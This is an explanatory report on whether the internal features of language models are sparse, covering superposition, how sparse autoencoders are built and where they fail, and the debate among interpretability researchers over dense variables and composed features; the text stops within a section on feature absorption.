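# Are the features in language models really sparse, and what could planted data or a Fourier transformer tell us?

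## What does it mean for a feature to be sparse, and what does a sparse autoencoder assume?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on a language model's internal activity, hoping to break that activity into parts a person can understand. It is one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks produce their outputs. The autoencoder rewrites each snapshot of the model's internal state as a sum of a few directions drawn from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Many of these directions have a recognisable meaning, such as "text in Arabic script". Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that simpler methods have beaten sparse autoencoders at detecting known concepts and at steering a model's output, but defend them as a way to discover concepts that nobody specified in advance.

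"Sparse" means that only a few directions are in use at any one time. A sparse autoencoder gives sparse descriptions because it is designed to. Whether the language model itself contains sparse features is a separate, unsettled question. A further question is whether a sparse autoencoder would show us either way.

### Activation vectors, features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a layer of 512 neurons in a small model, so each activation vector there is a list of 512 numbers, or a point in 512-dimensional space.

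Most of the 512 numbers don't have a meaning of their own. For example, one neuron in that model responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions, which are fixed patterns across many neurons. In two dimensions, (0.6, 0.8) is a direction, and the activation vector (3, 4) lies five units along it. The best-known evidence that directions carry meaning comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

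A feature is a variable that the network itself represents, and most researchers take it to be a direction in activation space. This definition is loose. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered several alternatives. If any function of the input counts as a feature, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat". If only properties humans understand count, we exclude any that a network has discovered before us. They settled on properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, and admitted that this is slightly circular. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, still list the nature of features among the field's most significant open questions.

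A space of 512 dimensions can hold only 512 directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not all at right angles. Elhage and colleagues showed this in a toy network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. With dense features, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, and their directions formed a pentagon.

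The pentagon shows why superposition depends on sparsity. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is on at strength 1, a measurement along its neighbour's direction gives 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) even if the neighbour is off. A network can filter out this interference by subtracting a small constant and setting negative results to zero. But if two features are on at strength 1 and the one between them is off, their sum points exactly along the middle feature's direction, with length 0.62. The activation vector is then the same as if only the middle feature were on, at strength 0.62. If features are independent, a given pair is on together in one of every ten thousand inputs when each feature is on one time in a hundred, but in a quarter of inputs when each is on half the time.

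Sparsity can reduce the number of dimensions needed to store a set of features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng) cites a classical result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If at most k out of m features are active on any input, on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions are enough, provided that the decoding can be non-linear. For ten active features out of 100,000, the formula gives about 92 dimensions, up to a constant factor.

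### Density and L0

The density of a feature is the share of inputs on which it is active. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens of Bricken and colleagues' model, so a feature active on exactly those tokens would have a density of 0.0013. Any cutoff between sparse and dense is a convention, and *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) uses 0.1. Density also depends on the text used to measure it, and the same feature would be active on nearly every token of an Arabic newspaper.

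L0 is the number of features active on one input, and researchers usually report its average. The average L0 equals the sum of all the features' densities, so a low average L0 does not imply low densities. For example, an average L0 of 10 could come from a thousand features with density 0.01 or from ten features that are always on.

The literature uses "sparse" both for inputs that activate few features and for features that activate on few inputs. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) states the sparsity hypothesis in the first sense: a typical activation vector needs only a small number of features, far fewer than it has dimensions. Ten permanently active features in a 512-dimensional space would satisfy this hypothesis. Deng and colleagues also expect most features to be active on relatively few inputs, but that is a further claim. A dataset can mix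 rare and common features while keeping few active on a typical input. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activation vectors from 16,384 features, of which 34 are active on average. The mean density is therefore about 0.2%, but the features' base firing probabilities range from 0.05% to 40%.

### The generative model

Most of the work in this area starts from one picture of where an activation vector x comes from:

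x = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + sₘfₘ + ε

Each fᵢ is the fixed direction of one feature, and its coefficient sᵢ, usually zero or positive, measures how strongly that feature is present in this input. The noise term ε is whatever the features don't explain. For a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon, the coefficients for "tennis", "Novak Djokovic" and "England" would be positive, and those for "Arabic script" and "DNA sequence" would be zero.

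Sparsity is the assumption that on most inputs most of the coefficients sᵢ are zero. It is separate from linearity, the assumption that x is a sum of fixed directions, and from superposition, the assumption that m exceeds the number of dimensions. In their toy data, Elhage and colleagues control sparsity with a parameter S. Each coefficient is zero with probability S and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If S is zero, the equation still holds, but every feature is dense. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, also writes data as a sum of fixed directions, generally with every coefficient non-zero. So evidence that features are directions is not evidence that they are sparse.

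Sparsity also makes the problem solvable. When there are more features than dimensions, infinitely many sets of coefficients produce the same x, even if all the directions are known, so some restriction is needed to pick one out. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that a model's representations are exact sums of at most K features, that the feature directions are well behaved, and that the inputs cover a rich enough range of feature combinations. They prove that, under these conditions, no other dictionary of the same general type can represent the inputs with fewer features per input, and any smaller dictionary must use at least twice as many on some inputs.

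The theorem shows that if a sparse description exists, it is close to unique. It does not prove that sparse features exist. Researchers have a strong motive to assume sparsity, because without it or some other restriction there is no single answer to find. But that motive is not evidence that the features are sparse.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions and coefficients from the activation vectors alone. The older version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, has two steps:

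z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a constant vector b from the activation vector, multiplies by a matrix E, adds a second constant vector c and applies the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero. The result, z, is a long list of numbers, one for each latent, and a latent is active when its number is above zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of the matrix D is the direction for one latent, and the columns together are the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each column by its latent's entry in z, sums the results and adds b back to produce a reconstruction x̂. Ideally, the columns of D match the true directions fᵢ and the entries of z match the coefficients sᵢ.

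Training adjusts E, D, b and c so as to make this loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the activation vector and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of all the entries of z multiplied by a number λ that the researcher sets. Ideally, the penalty would be on the number of active latents, but that number changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. L1 is a smooth enough substitute. It works only if the columns of D have a fixed length, since otherwise halving z and doubling D would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

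The L1 penalty shrinks activations, as a case with a single latent shows. Suppose x − b lies exactly along the latent's direction, which has length 1, with strength s. The loss is then (s − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = s − λ/2, or at z = 0 if s is below λ/2. With λ = 1, a true strength of 3 gives an activation of 2.5, and a true strength of 0.4 gives 0. Gao and colleagues consider this shrinkage of every positive activation a defect of L1.

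Their remedy is the TopK autoencoder, which drops the penalty and limits the count directly:

z = TopK(E(x − b))

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets all others to zero. The decoder is unchanged, and L0 is k for every input, even those with little in them, such as the marker that opens a text. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a variant that lets L0 vary from input to input. In each version the researcher sets the level of sparsity, through λ or k. Nobody knows the right L0 for a language model, and *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that latents mix correlated features together when L0 is too low or too high.

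### Three claims that sound alike

People who say that features are sparse may mean one of three things. The first is a claim about the data, that causes that each occur rarely can describe text. This is very plausible, since, as Elhage and colleagues point out, most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King. The second is a claim about the network, that the variables it computes with are rarely active. The third is a claim about the autoencoder, that its latents are rarely active.

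The claim about latents holds by construction, because a TopK autoencoder with n latents has an average density of k/n, whatever the activation vectors contain. Gao and colleagues trained several autoencoders on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. One had 2,048 latents with k = 512, so its average density was 25%. Others had 131,072 latents, which at k = 128 gives an average density of 0.1%. The language model is the same in both cases, so this 250-fold difference comes entirely from the choice of n and k. These fix only the average, so a few latents can be dense if the others are rarer to compensate.

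Sparse latents do not establish that the features in the data are sparse either. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide autoencoder with only one active latent per input (k = 1) could reconstruct any activation vectors perfectly by covering the whole space with latents, without revealing any structure.

An autoencoder can learn sparse latents even when the variables the network uses are dense. Suppose every text is about exactly one of 1,024 equally common topics, and the network represents each topic as a ten-digit binary number, with each digit stored along its own direction. Later layers read the digits one at a time. Each digit is 1 for half of the topics, so each of the network's variables has a density of 50%. A TopK autoencoder with 1,024 latents and k = 1 can still reconstruct every activation vector exactly by giving each topic its own latent, with a density of about 0.1%.

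Bricken and colleagues recognized that their latents might reflect only structure in the training data, with no relevance to how the network functions. To test this, they set the Arabic-script latent to zero inside the running model, and the model's predictions of Arabic text got worse. This is good evidence that the direction matters to the output, but it does not show that the network has a separate variable for Arabic script. In the invented case, removing one topic's latent would also damage the output on that topic and no other, although the network has no variable for the topic. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether networks are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

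Loose vocabulary makes the claims harder to separate. Many papers, including *Towards Monosemanticity*, call the autoencoder's units "features". Sharkey and colleagues prefer "latents", which leaves open whether a given latent matches any feature.

### The density hypothesis

The opposing view, which this report calls the "density hypothesis", is that much of what activation vectors carry consists of variables active on a large share of inputs. The term has no settled definition. The strong version is that most of the network's variables are dense, and the weak version is that some important ones are, possibly alongside many sparse ones.

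A handful of well-confirmed dense variables would be enough evidence for the weak version. The strong version is about proportions, and it is unclear what to count. In a layer with ten features that are always on and 10,000 features with density 0.001, 99.9% of the features are sparse. But on a typical input, about twenty features are active, and ten of them are dense. If those ten have large coefficients, they may account for most of the activation vector's length.

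The linear representation hypothesis says that networks represent concepts as directions. Sharkey and colleagues separate a weak form, in which some concepts are directions, from a strong form, in which all are. They report good support for the weak form and counterexamples to the strong one in some models. In arguments about density, too, people could easily treat evidence for a weak claim as evidence for a strong one.

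Whether a variable counts as "active" also depends on how we write it. A variable that is on for 95% of inputs, always at the same strength, can be rewritten as a constant plus a correction needed on the other 5%, and that correction is sparse. This doesn't work for a variable that is on half the time, or for one that varies continuously and is almost never zero. For these variables, the density hypothesis is a substantive claim, since rewriting them this way doesn't make them sparse.

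### Why researchers turn to cases with a known answer

No one has a list of a language model's true features, so we can't settle this directly by looking up their densities. Developers design the training process, but the internal variables it produces have no labels. Researchers disagree about what makes a direction a true feature, and Peng and colleagues note that even the number of features is unknown.

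That leaves indirect signs of success, such as a small reconstruction error or latents that people can interpret. Bricken and colleagues spent a while looking for a single measure of whether their autoencoder was working, and found none that satisfied them. The infinitely wide autoencoder shows why reconstruction error cannot be that measure. Interpretable latents are not conclusive either, since all 1,024 topic latents in the invented case would be easy to interpret.

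This is why researchers are interested in artificial cases. An experimenter can choose the features' directions and densities, generate activation vectors from them, train an autoencoder on those vectors and compare its dictionary with the planted features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower-bound test, since an autoencoder that fails on data that meet its own assumptions is unlikely to work on a real language model. Success is less informative because the experimenter chose how sparse the data are, so it is evidence about the autoencoder but not about language models.

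A small trained network that researchers have already decoded offers a different kind of check, because nobody planted its variables. The standard example is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number. This task is called modular addition. The network learned a method based on sines and cosines, which researchers worked out only after training.

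## Why would a language model's features be sparse, and why might they not be?

The usual argument for sparse features is that a language model deals with far more things than its activation vectors have dimensions, and most of those things are absent from any given text. Superposition lets the model represent more features than dimensions, but only if few features are active at once. So if a language model uses superposition on a large scale, most of its features must be sparse.

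It is hard to dispute that most things are absent from most texts, but the premise about the number of features is less secure. Garg and colleagues think superposition is probably necessary because generating text involves so many concepts, and models can recall facts that matter to almost none of their inputs. But a model can recall a fact without having a feature for it, as Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024).

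Smith borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A system represents a rule explicitly if some part of it stands for the rule, as a cell in a spreadsheet stands for a number. It represents the rule tacitly if it behaves according to the rule but no part of it stands for the rule. For example, a network could use various circuits and heuristics to make only legal knight moves, without any variable for how knights move. Smith also discusses AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess partly by searching through possible continuations. If AlphaZero ranks a move highly because of a deep search, the ranking appears somewhere in the program, but the reasons for it may not.

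So we can't count a model's features by counting the facts it can recall. Nobody knows how much this lowers the count. A model might store its knowledge of Wimbledon champions in its weights and still need an active variable for tennis to retrieve it. Smith argues against the view that everything a network computes with is a direction that people can understand, and he has since written that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been a better title. But that view could be false whether a network's features are mostly sparse or dense.

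### How much interference can a network tolerate?

The remaining premise, that superposition needs sparsity, is one we can calculate. Suppose each feature has a random direction of length 1, and a later layer measures a feature by taking the dot product of the activation vector with that direction. Garg and colleagues write such a readout as a sum. If the network uses the same directions for storing and for reading, the readout of feature i is

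ŝᵢ = sᵢ + Σ sⱼ(fᵢ · fⱼ), summed over every j other than i

The first term is the right answer, and the rest is interference. The dot product fᵢ · fⱼ is the part of fⱼ that lies along fᵢ. A direction of length 1 has d coordinates whose squares add up to 1, so each squared coordinate averages 1/d. The squared dot product of two random directions also averages 1/d. The dot products are as often negative as positive, so they partly cancel, and the expected squared error is the sum of their expected squares. With k other features active at strength 1, that sum is k/d, so the typical error is √(k/d).

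The table gives the result for d = 2,304, the width of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The figures in the last column hold if the errors follow a bell curve.

| Other features active (k) | Typical error | Chance that an absent feature reads above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.09 | 4 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 0.66 | 22% |
| 8,000 | 1.86 | 39% |

A feature should read 1 when it is active at strength 1 and 0 when it is inactive, but other active features add error to the reading. With twenty others active, a later layer could read 100,000 features and almost never get a false positive. With a thousand active, it would get about 22,000. With 8,000 active, the error would be larger than the signal.

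This is a little too pessimistic about dense features. A feature that is always on at the same strength adds the same amount to a given readout on every input, and a later layer can subtract that constant, so only variation in a feature's activation causes error. If 2,000 features are each on half the time, about 1,000 are on at once, but subtracting the constant part reduces the error from 0.66 to 0.47.

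The calculation can also understate the error, because it gives only the typical case. In the worst case all the interference has the same sign, and the error is about k/√d, or 0.42 for twenty features. Guaranteeing accuracy on every combination of k features therefore requires the number of dimensions to grow with k². Garg and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, k² dimensions are enough for a linear readout and no choice of directions does much better. This limit holds even if the network reads features along different directions from those it stores them along, or adds a constant and an activation function to the readout. The number of dimensions needed depends on the total number of stored features only through its logarithm. So the width of a network mainly limits how many features can be active at once, and has much less effect on how many it can store.

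A network can give up to d dense variables directions at right angles to each other, with no interference, but it has no good way to fit in many more if later layers must read them in one linear step. That is why the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues dropped the dense features they had no dimensions for. As the features became sparser, the most important ones were the last to share their dimensions.

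So a network has room for at most roughly as many dense variables as it has dimensions, which is a high limit. If fifty sparse features are active on a typical input and can use all 2,304 dimensions, the typical error is 0.15. If 1,152 dense variables take up half of the dimensions, the sparse features share the other half and their error rises only to 0.21. The network could then hold an enormous number of sparse features, even though 1,152 of the roughly 1,200 variables active on a typical input were dense. Interference is a good reason to think that most of a very large set of features would be sparse, but we can't infer from it whether a model has ten dense variables or a thousand, or how much of the computation depends on them.

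### Bushnaq's animal-drawing network

In December 2023 Lucius Bushnaq, another interpretability researcher, argued that the variables a network computes with are unlikely to be sparse at all. He was commenting on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue by ryan_greenblatt, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023). Nanda had asked him to explain an apparent success of sparse autoencoders. If an autoencoder has sixteen times as many latents as the layer has dimensions, and half of them are interpretable, the layer seems to have eight times as many meaningful directions as dimensions. Nanda asked whether that wasn't clear evidence of superposition.

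Bushnaq answered with a thought experiment about a network that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers work out what the user wants and summarise it in fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers draw the picture from these numbers with purely geometric procedures, none of which uses the concept of a giraffe. The fifty numbers are dense, since every animal has some size and some degree of furriness.

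If a researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on the later layers, using many requests for different animals, Bushnaq guesses that its latents would be "giraffe", "elephant" and so on, and that a larger dictionary would add more specific ones such as "fat giraffe". There could easily be more latents than the network has dimensions. The researcher might then conclude that the network had fitted a huge number of animals into a small space, when it was actually using fifty variables that fitted easily.

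The two descriptions also lead to different predictions. If someone directly set the fifty numbers to values that fit a unicorn, the network would draw a unicorn, even if the training data contained none and the earlier layers could never have produced those values. We couldn't predict this from a catalogue of known animals. To understand how the network draws, we would need to know what the later layers do with size and furriness.

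Bushnaq argues more generally that good summary variables combine freely. Temperature and volume are good variables for describing a gas because any temperature can go with any volume, and you can't infer one from the other. A few such variables can describe a wide range of situations, and all of them can be active at once. He thinks sparse variables are partly redundant, so a network would benefit from compressing them. For example, an image might contain any of thousands of brown, branchy objects, each of them rare. A network could summarise them with one variable for how tree-like an object is and another for its size. An autoencoder might then divide this two-dimensional space into "bush", "fir" and "house". With more latents, it might also split "bush" into species.

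The claim about redundancy is only partly right. "Giraffe" and "elephant" are redundant if each picture shows exactly one animal, because the presence of one rules out the other. But sparse variables can also be independent, as they are in Elhage and colleagues' toy data, and then none of them carries any information about the rest. They are still compressible, because a variable that is on 1% of the time carries only about 0.08 bits, while one that is on half the time carries a full bit. Superposition exploits this, and it still works when several features are present together. A dense code like the fifty numbers is efficient for describing one thing, but if a user asks for a giraffe beside an elephant, a single variable for size can't describe both, and the network needs a second set of numbers.

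Nanda and Bushnaq also disagreed in the thread about what makes a description simple. For Nanda, an autoencoder provides a low-dimensional summary because only a few latents are active on each input. Bushnaq wanted a short, fixed list of variables that is enough for every input, and by that standard a dictionary larger than the original space makes the description less simple. "Giraffe" is therefore a simpler description than fifty numbers by Nanda's standard, but not by Bushnaq's, because the full list would have to include thousands of animals. We can't tell from either standard which variables the later layers read.

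Bushnaq returned to this point with Bilal Chughtai in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025). They distinguish features of the activations, which describe statistical patterns in the vectors, from features of the model, which are the variables its computations use. In their example, a network represents red and blue squares and circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. They expect an autoencoder with four latents to learn the four combinations of colour and shape. Smith makes a similar point with three colours and three shapes, where a large dictionary could memorise nine combinations instead of learning six basic features.

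These examples all rest on assumptions about what the later layers do, so they show what could happen but not how often it does. Sam Marks, replying to Bushnaq, described an experiment that addresses part of that question. If latents only reflect patterns in the text, they should look just as good when the language model has learned nothing. Marks, Aaron Mueller and David Bau trained autoencoders on Pythia-70m, a small language model, and on the same model with randomised weights. On the random network, the best latents responded to single tokens such as "man", and most latents were active on more than 10% of tokens with no obvious pattern. The latents from the trained model looked much better.

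So training the language model affects what an autoencoder finds. But the animal-drawing network would probably pass the same test. Before training, it has no numbers for size and furriness, so giraffes have no particular place in its activation space. After training, giraffes have a place there, and an autoencoder can learn a latent for that place even though the network has no variable for giraffes.

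### nostalgebraist's reply

The fullest reply in the comments under the dialogue by ryan_greenblatt and colleagues came from nostalgebraist, who accepted the analysis of the animal-drawing network but denied that a language model is like it. The drawing network does the same thing on every input. A language model can do a huge number of things, which nostalgebraist calls tasks, but it does roughly one of them on any given input.

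Suppose each task has its own set of freely combining variables, like size and furriness for drawing animals. To keep all of these variables available at all times, the network would need far more dimensions than it has. Most of that capacity would be wasted on combinations that no text calls for, such as the animal being drawn having a certain height while the current Latin sentence is in the subjunctive, a piece of Rust code is half finished and an opinion columnist is very right-wing.

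Since the tasks don't occur together, the network can use the same dimensions for all of them. The variables within a task combine freely and are often all active, but they are sparse across the training text because the task is rare. On this view, superposition takes place between tasks, and a variable can be dense in Bushnaq's sense without being dense overall.

Some invented numbers show how much this helps. Suppose a model has 1,000 equally common tasks, each with its own fifty variables, and does one task at a time. Only fifty of its 50,000 variables are active on any input, so each is active on 0.1% of inputs. If the variables have random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the typical interference is 0.15. If every task were active on every input, the interference would be 4.7, and the scheme would fail.

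A sparse autoencoder trained on this model could learn the model's own fifty variables for each task, which would take 50,000 latents and give an L0 of 50. Or it could learn a lookup code, with a separate latent for each combination of values, such as one for each animal. With 1,000 latents per task, this would take a million latents but bring L0 down to 1. The sparsity penalty favours the lookup code, but the limited size of the dictionary favours the model's own variables, because every other task needs latents too. nostalgebraist thinks the limit on dictionary size may well have the stronger effect.

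Bushnaq later put this picture in mathematical form with Jake Mendel. Their *Circuits in Superposition* (2024) describes how to pack many small networks into one large one, provided the small networks are sparse, meaning that only a few of them run on any input. Each small network can represent things in any way within its own part of the space, and its variables "don't have to be sparse or linear".

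*Circuits in superposition 2* (2025) corrects errors in the original mathematics. In the new construction, variables of the same circuit never share neurons, since they are often active together, while two variables from different circuits may share at most one. If the large network has D neurons per layer, each circuit has w, and z circuits run at once, the squared interference from storage is about zw/D. This is the k/d of the earlier calculation, since zw is the number of variables in use.

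Computing in superposition is harder than storing information in it. A circuit's weights remain in place when it is idle, so signals from active circuits leak into idle ones and return as noise at the next layer. The number of circuits that a network can store grows exponentially with its number of neurons, D. But if each circuit needs w neurons and z circuits run at a time, the network can support only about D²/(z²w²) circuits, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With D = 2,304 and w = 10, giving each circuit its own neurons would leave room for 230. The formula allows 53,000 if one runs at a time, 2,100 if five do, and only about 130 if twenty do, which is fewer than the network could hold without superposition.

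Those constants may matter a lot. *Rotations in superposition* (2025) tests a network whose hand-written weights make it perform many small rotations, each only when needed. The construction worked when the number of circuits times (w/D)² was below 0.004. By that limit, the network in the example could run only about 210 circuits, fewer than it could run if each had its own neurons. Training may well find a better solution than the hand-written one, but it is still easier to show that a network could store thousands of rare variables than that it could compute with them.

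### What counts as a task?

Much of nostalgebraist's reply depends on the word "task", which the reply doesn't define. If any rare situation counts as a task, then the claim that tasks are sparse is true by definition. Drawing a giraffe and drawing an elephant would be separate tasks, which would define Bushnaq's example away without answering it.

Circuits offer a better definition of a task. In Bushnaq and Mendel's framework, a task corresponds to a group of variables that a network uses together and that are all zero when the task is absent. Drawing giraffes and drawing elephants are then one task, because both use size and furriness. This definition also makes the claim testable, since a network might have no such groups. Bushnaq and Mendel say they don't know whether real data are sparse in the way that would lead a network to learn these groups.

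Language models also plausibly do several things at once. A Python program with French comments calls for Python, French and some knowledge of the program's purpose. The reply can still hold if a moderate number of tasks are active together. If ten of the 1,000 tasks are active at once, each variable's density rises to 1%, which is still sparse, but the interference is 0.47, already uncomfortably large for variables with a strength of 1. With fifty tasks active, it would exceed 1. The reply therefore depends on models doing few tasks at once, and nobody has counted how many they do.

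Some variables probably belong to every task. Position is the clearest case, since every token has one. Chughtai and Bushnaq mention in passing that an autoencoder trained on the vectors entering the first layer of GPT-2 small learns a set of latents for position. They describe position as a curve in activation space, with each latent covering a small stretch of it. The latents are therefore sparse even though position is always present. We can't infer the network's own variables from these latents, because the network might divide the curve into a hundred pieces where the autoencoder found five hundred, or use position as a continuous quantity.

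A language model might also have a dense variable for confidence, because it predicts every next token with some degree of certainty, whether the text is Latin or Rust. Syntax is harder to classify. Nearly every token has some grammatical role, but only a minority are verbs, and a model might use separate variables for the grammar of Latin and the syntax of Rust.

nostalgebraist's argument doesn't exclude such shared variables, and the interference calculation shows that a network could afford hundreds of them. The reply is therefore strong against the claim that most of a language model's variables are dense. Against the weaker claim, that some important ones are, it has little force. The variables that every task needs are also the ones we should most expect a network to keep in dimensions of their own.

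### Does the reply concede the objection?

nostalgebraist agrees that if there is only one task and the dictionary is big, a sparse autoencoder "does behave pathologically" in the way Bushnaq describes. The hope is that a limited dictionary will prevent this when there are many tasks. Marks adds a reason for optimism, arguing that an autoencoder with few latents to spare does best by learning directions it can combine. For example, if the data contain clusters at y, z and y + z, latents for y and z cover all three.

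How much protection this gives depends on the size of the dictionary relative to the number of tasks. A lookup code for the 1,000 invented tasks needs a million latents, or 1,000 per task. Smith mentions an Anthropic autoencoder with 34 million latents, which would be enough for 34,000 tasks of this kind. Because a latent for a common combination reduces the loss on more inputs, an autoencoder might well use a lookup code for the tasks a model does most often and keep the model's own variables for the rest, or miss the rarest tasks altogether.

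The remaining dispute is partly about where to measure density. In the invented example, "size" has a density of 0.1% across all text, but it is always active when the model draws an animal. An autoencoder trained on all text could correctly represent size as a sparse feature. To understand how the model draws, we would still need to know that size, furriness and forty-eight other variables are active together, and that "giraffe" is one combination of them. We would have to measure whether language models contain codes of this kind. We could use a small transformer that does arithmetic on only a few of its inputs to check which description an autoencoder learns.

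## Would a sparse autoencoder report sparse features even if the truth were dense?

A sparse autoencoder can report sparse features even when the true features are dense, as an example with two features shows. Suppose their directions, f₁ and f₂, are at right angles and have length 1, and both features are active at strength 1. The activation vector is then f₁ + f₂. With one latent for each feature, the L1 penalty is 2 (leaving out the factor λ) and L0 is 2. A single latent that points halfway between f₁ and f₂ gives the same reconstruction. By Pythagoras, f₁ + f₂ has length √2, so this latent needs an activation of about 1.41. The penalty falls from 2 to 1.41, and L0 from 2 to 1. If one latent replaced fifty such features, the penalty would fall from 50 to about 7.

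If each of the two features is active on half of inputs, independently of the other, an autoencoder with three latents can give one to "only the first", one to "only the second" and one to "both". An ordinary ReLU encoder can compute all three. For example, the latent for "only the first" is ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the strengths of the two features. This arrangement lowers the average penalty from 1 to 0.85. Each latent is active on 25% of inputs, half as often as each feature. With five such features and a latent for every combination, the autoencoder would have 31 latents, each active on about 3% of inputs.

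This is a lookup code, like the one with a latent for each animal. For a network that adds numbers, it might have a latent for each number. Its main drawback is the size of the dictionary, since each extra on-off feature doubles the number of combinations.

A lookup code is also less effective when feature strengths vary. If the two features have strengths 1 and 0.5, the autoencoder can use the "both" latent for the part they share and the first feature's latent for the rest. This lowers the L1 penalty from 1.5 to 1.21, but L0 is still 2. An L1 penalty therefore still favours the combined latent, while a TopK autoencoder that already allows two active latents gains nothing from it.

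### A toy study of composed features

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested whether training leads to such solutions. Their data imitate objects with one colour and one shape. There are two colours and two shapes, and each input contains one of the four possible pairs, all equally common. Each feature is therefore active on half of the inputs, and each pair on a quarter.

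A toy network of the kind that Elhage and colleagues studied compressed these four features into two dimensions. It stored the two colours in opposite directions along one axis and the two shapes in opposite directions along a perpendicular axis. Anders and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders on these two-dimensional vectors, using an L1 penalty.

In one version of the data, the colour and the shape always had the same strength. All five autoencoders strongly favoured directions that stood for pairs, and only one found any of the planted features. In another version the two strengths were independent, so the data no longer consisted of four fixed patterns. The autoencoders then learned the pairs even more cleanly, at almost every learning rate and penalty the team tried, which surprised the team. An extra penalty on latents with similar directions didn't help either, because the four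 pair directions are the four planted ones rotated by 45 degrees and are therefore just as far apart.

A commenter on the study replied that this looked like a success. The autoencoder receives only points in a plane, and a different set of directions could have produced the same points, so it can't tell from the training data which set the experimenter used. Anders agreed that another set could generate the same data, but thought that learning a different set would be a problem in a language model.

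Another commenter argued that the pairs describe the data better. When the strengths are equal, every point lies on a diagonal, and the L1 penalty is 41% higher for the planted directions than for the diagonal ones. When the strengths are independent, the points are spread evenly over a square and vary equally in every direction. The commenter therefore wasn't quite right to explain this case by calling the diagonals the square's principal directions. But the diagonals still have a slightly lower L1 penalty, averaging 0.94 against 1 for the planted directions if both dictionaries reconstruct the data exactly.

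The general point holds for networks of any size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that if two features always occur together, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. The network's later layers might treat the two features quite differently, but an ordinary sparse autoencoder is trained without information about what those layers do.

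Anders and colleagues also tried data in which 75% of inputs contained only one feature. These inputs lie on the planted axes, so the data now single out the experimenter's basis. More autoencoders found the planted features, but some still learned pairs, and neither the learning rate nor the penalty had a consistent effect.

The L1 penalty can't explain these last failures. With exact reconstruction, the planted directions would have an average penalty of 0.63 and the diagonals 0.77, so the autoencoders that learned pairs had found the solution with the higher penalty. They probably got stuck during training. Demian Till, whose earlier post had prompted the study, suspected the same of the equal-strength version, perhaps because the model had so few dimensions. If so, this part of the result may not carry over to large autoencoders.

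Anders and colleagues expect autoencoders to recover the true features when there are more colours and shapes. Ten colours and ten shapes, for example, make 20 features but 100 pairs, and each pair appears in only 1% of inputs. Their study is therefore good evidence that an autoencoder can replace dense features with sparser combinations, but poor evidence of how often this happens in a language model.

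### Feature absorption

A lookup code needs many latents, and nostalgebraist hoped that a limited dictionary would discourage it. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a related failure that needs no extra latents and arises when one feature implies another. For example, the token "short" always starts with S, but many other tokens do too. "Starts with S" is the parent feature, and "short" is the child.

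Suppose that an autoencoder has one latent for each. On the token "sun", only the parent's latent is active. On "short", both are active at strength 1, and the penalty is 2. Training can reduce this penalty by changing both latents together:

1. The decoder direction of the "short" latent takes on the "starts with S" direction, so this latent alone now supplies both features.
2. The encoder of the "starts with S" latent subtracts the "short" direction, so this latent stays off when the token is "short".

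The reconstruction is still exact, but only one latent is active on "short". The other latent is active on tokens that start with S, except "short", though anyone who inspected its strongest examples would probably still label it "starts with S".

Chanin and colleagues prove that this change lowers the loss. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. On "short", the parent's latent has activation 1 − δ and the child's has activation 1, so the total is 2 − δ. The reconstruction is exact for every δ, so the loss is lowest at full absorption. In their proof, the child's decoder direction grows longer as it absorbs the parent, which real training usually prevents. But full absorption still gives the lowest loss if we hold the length at 1, because the total is then 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1.

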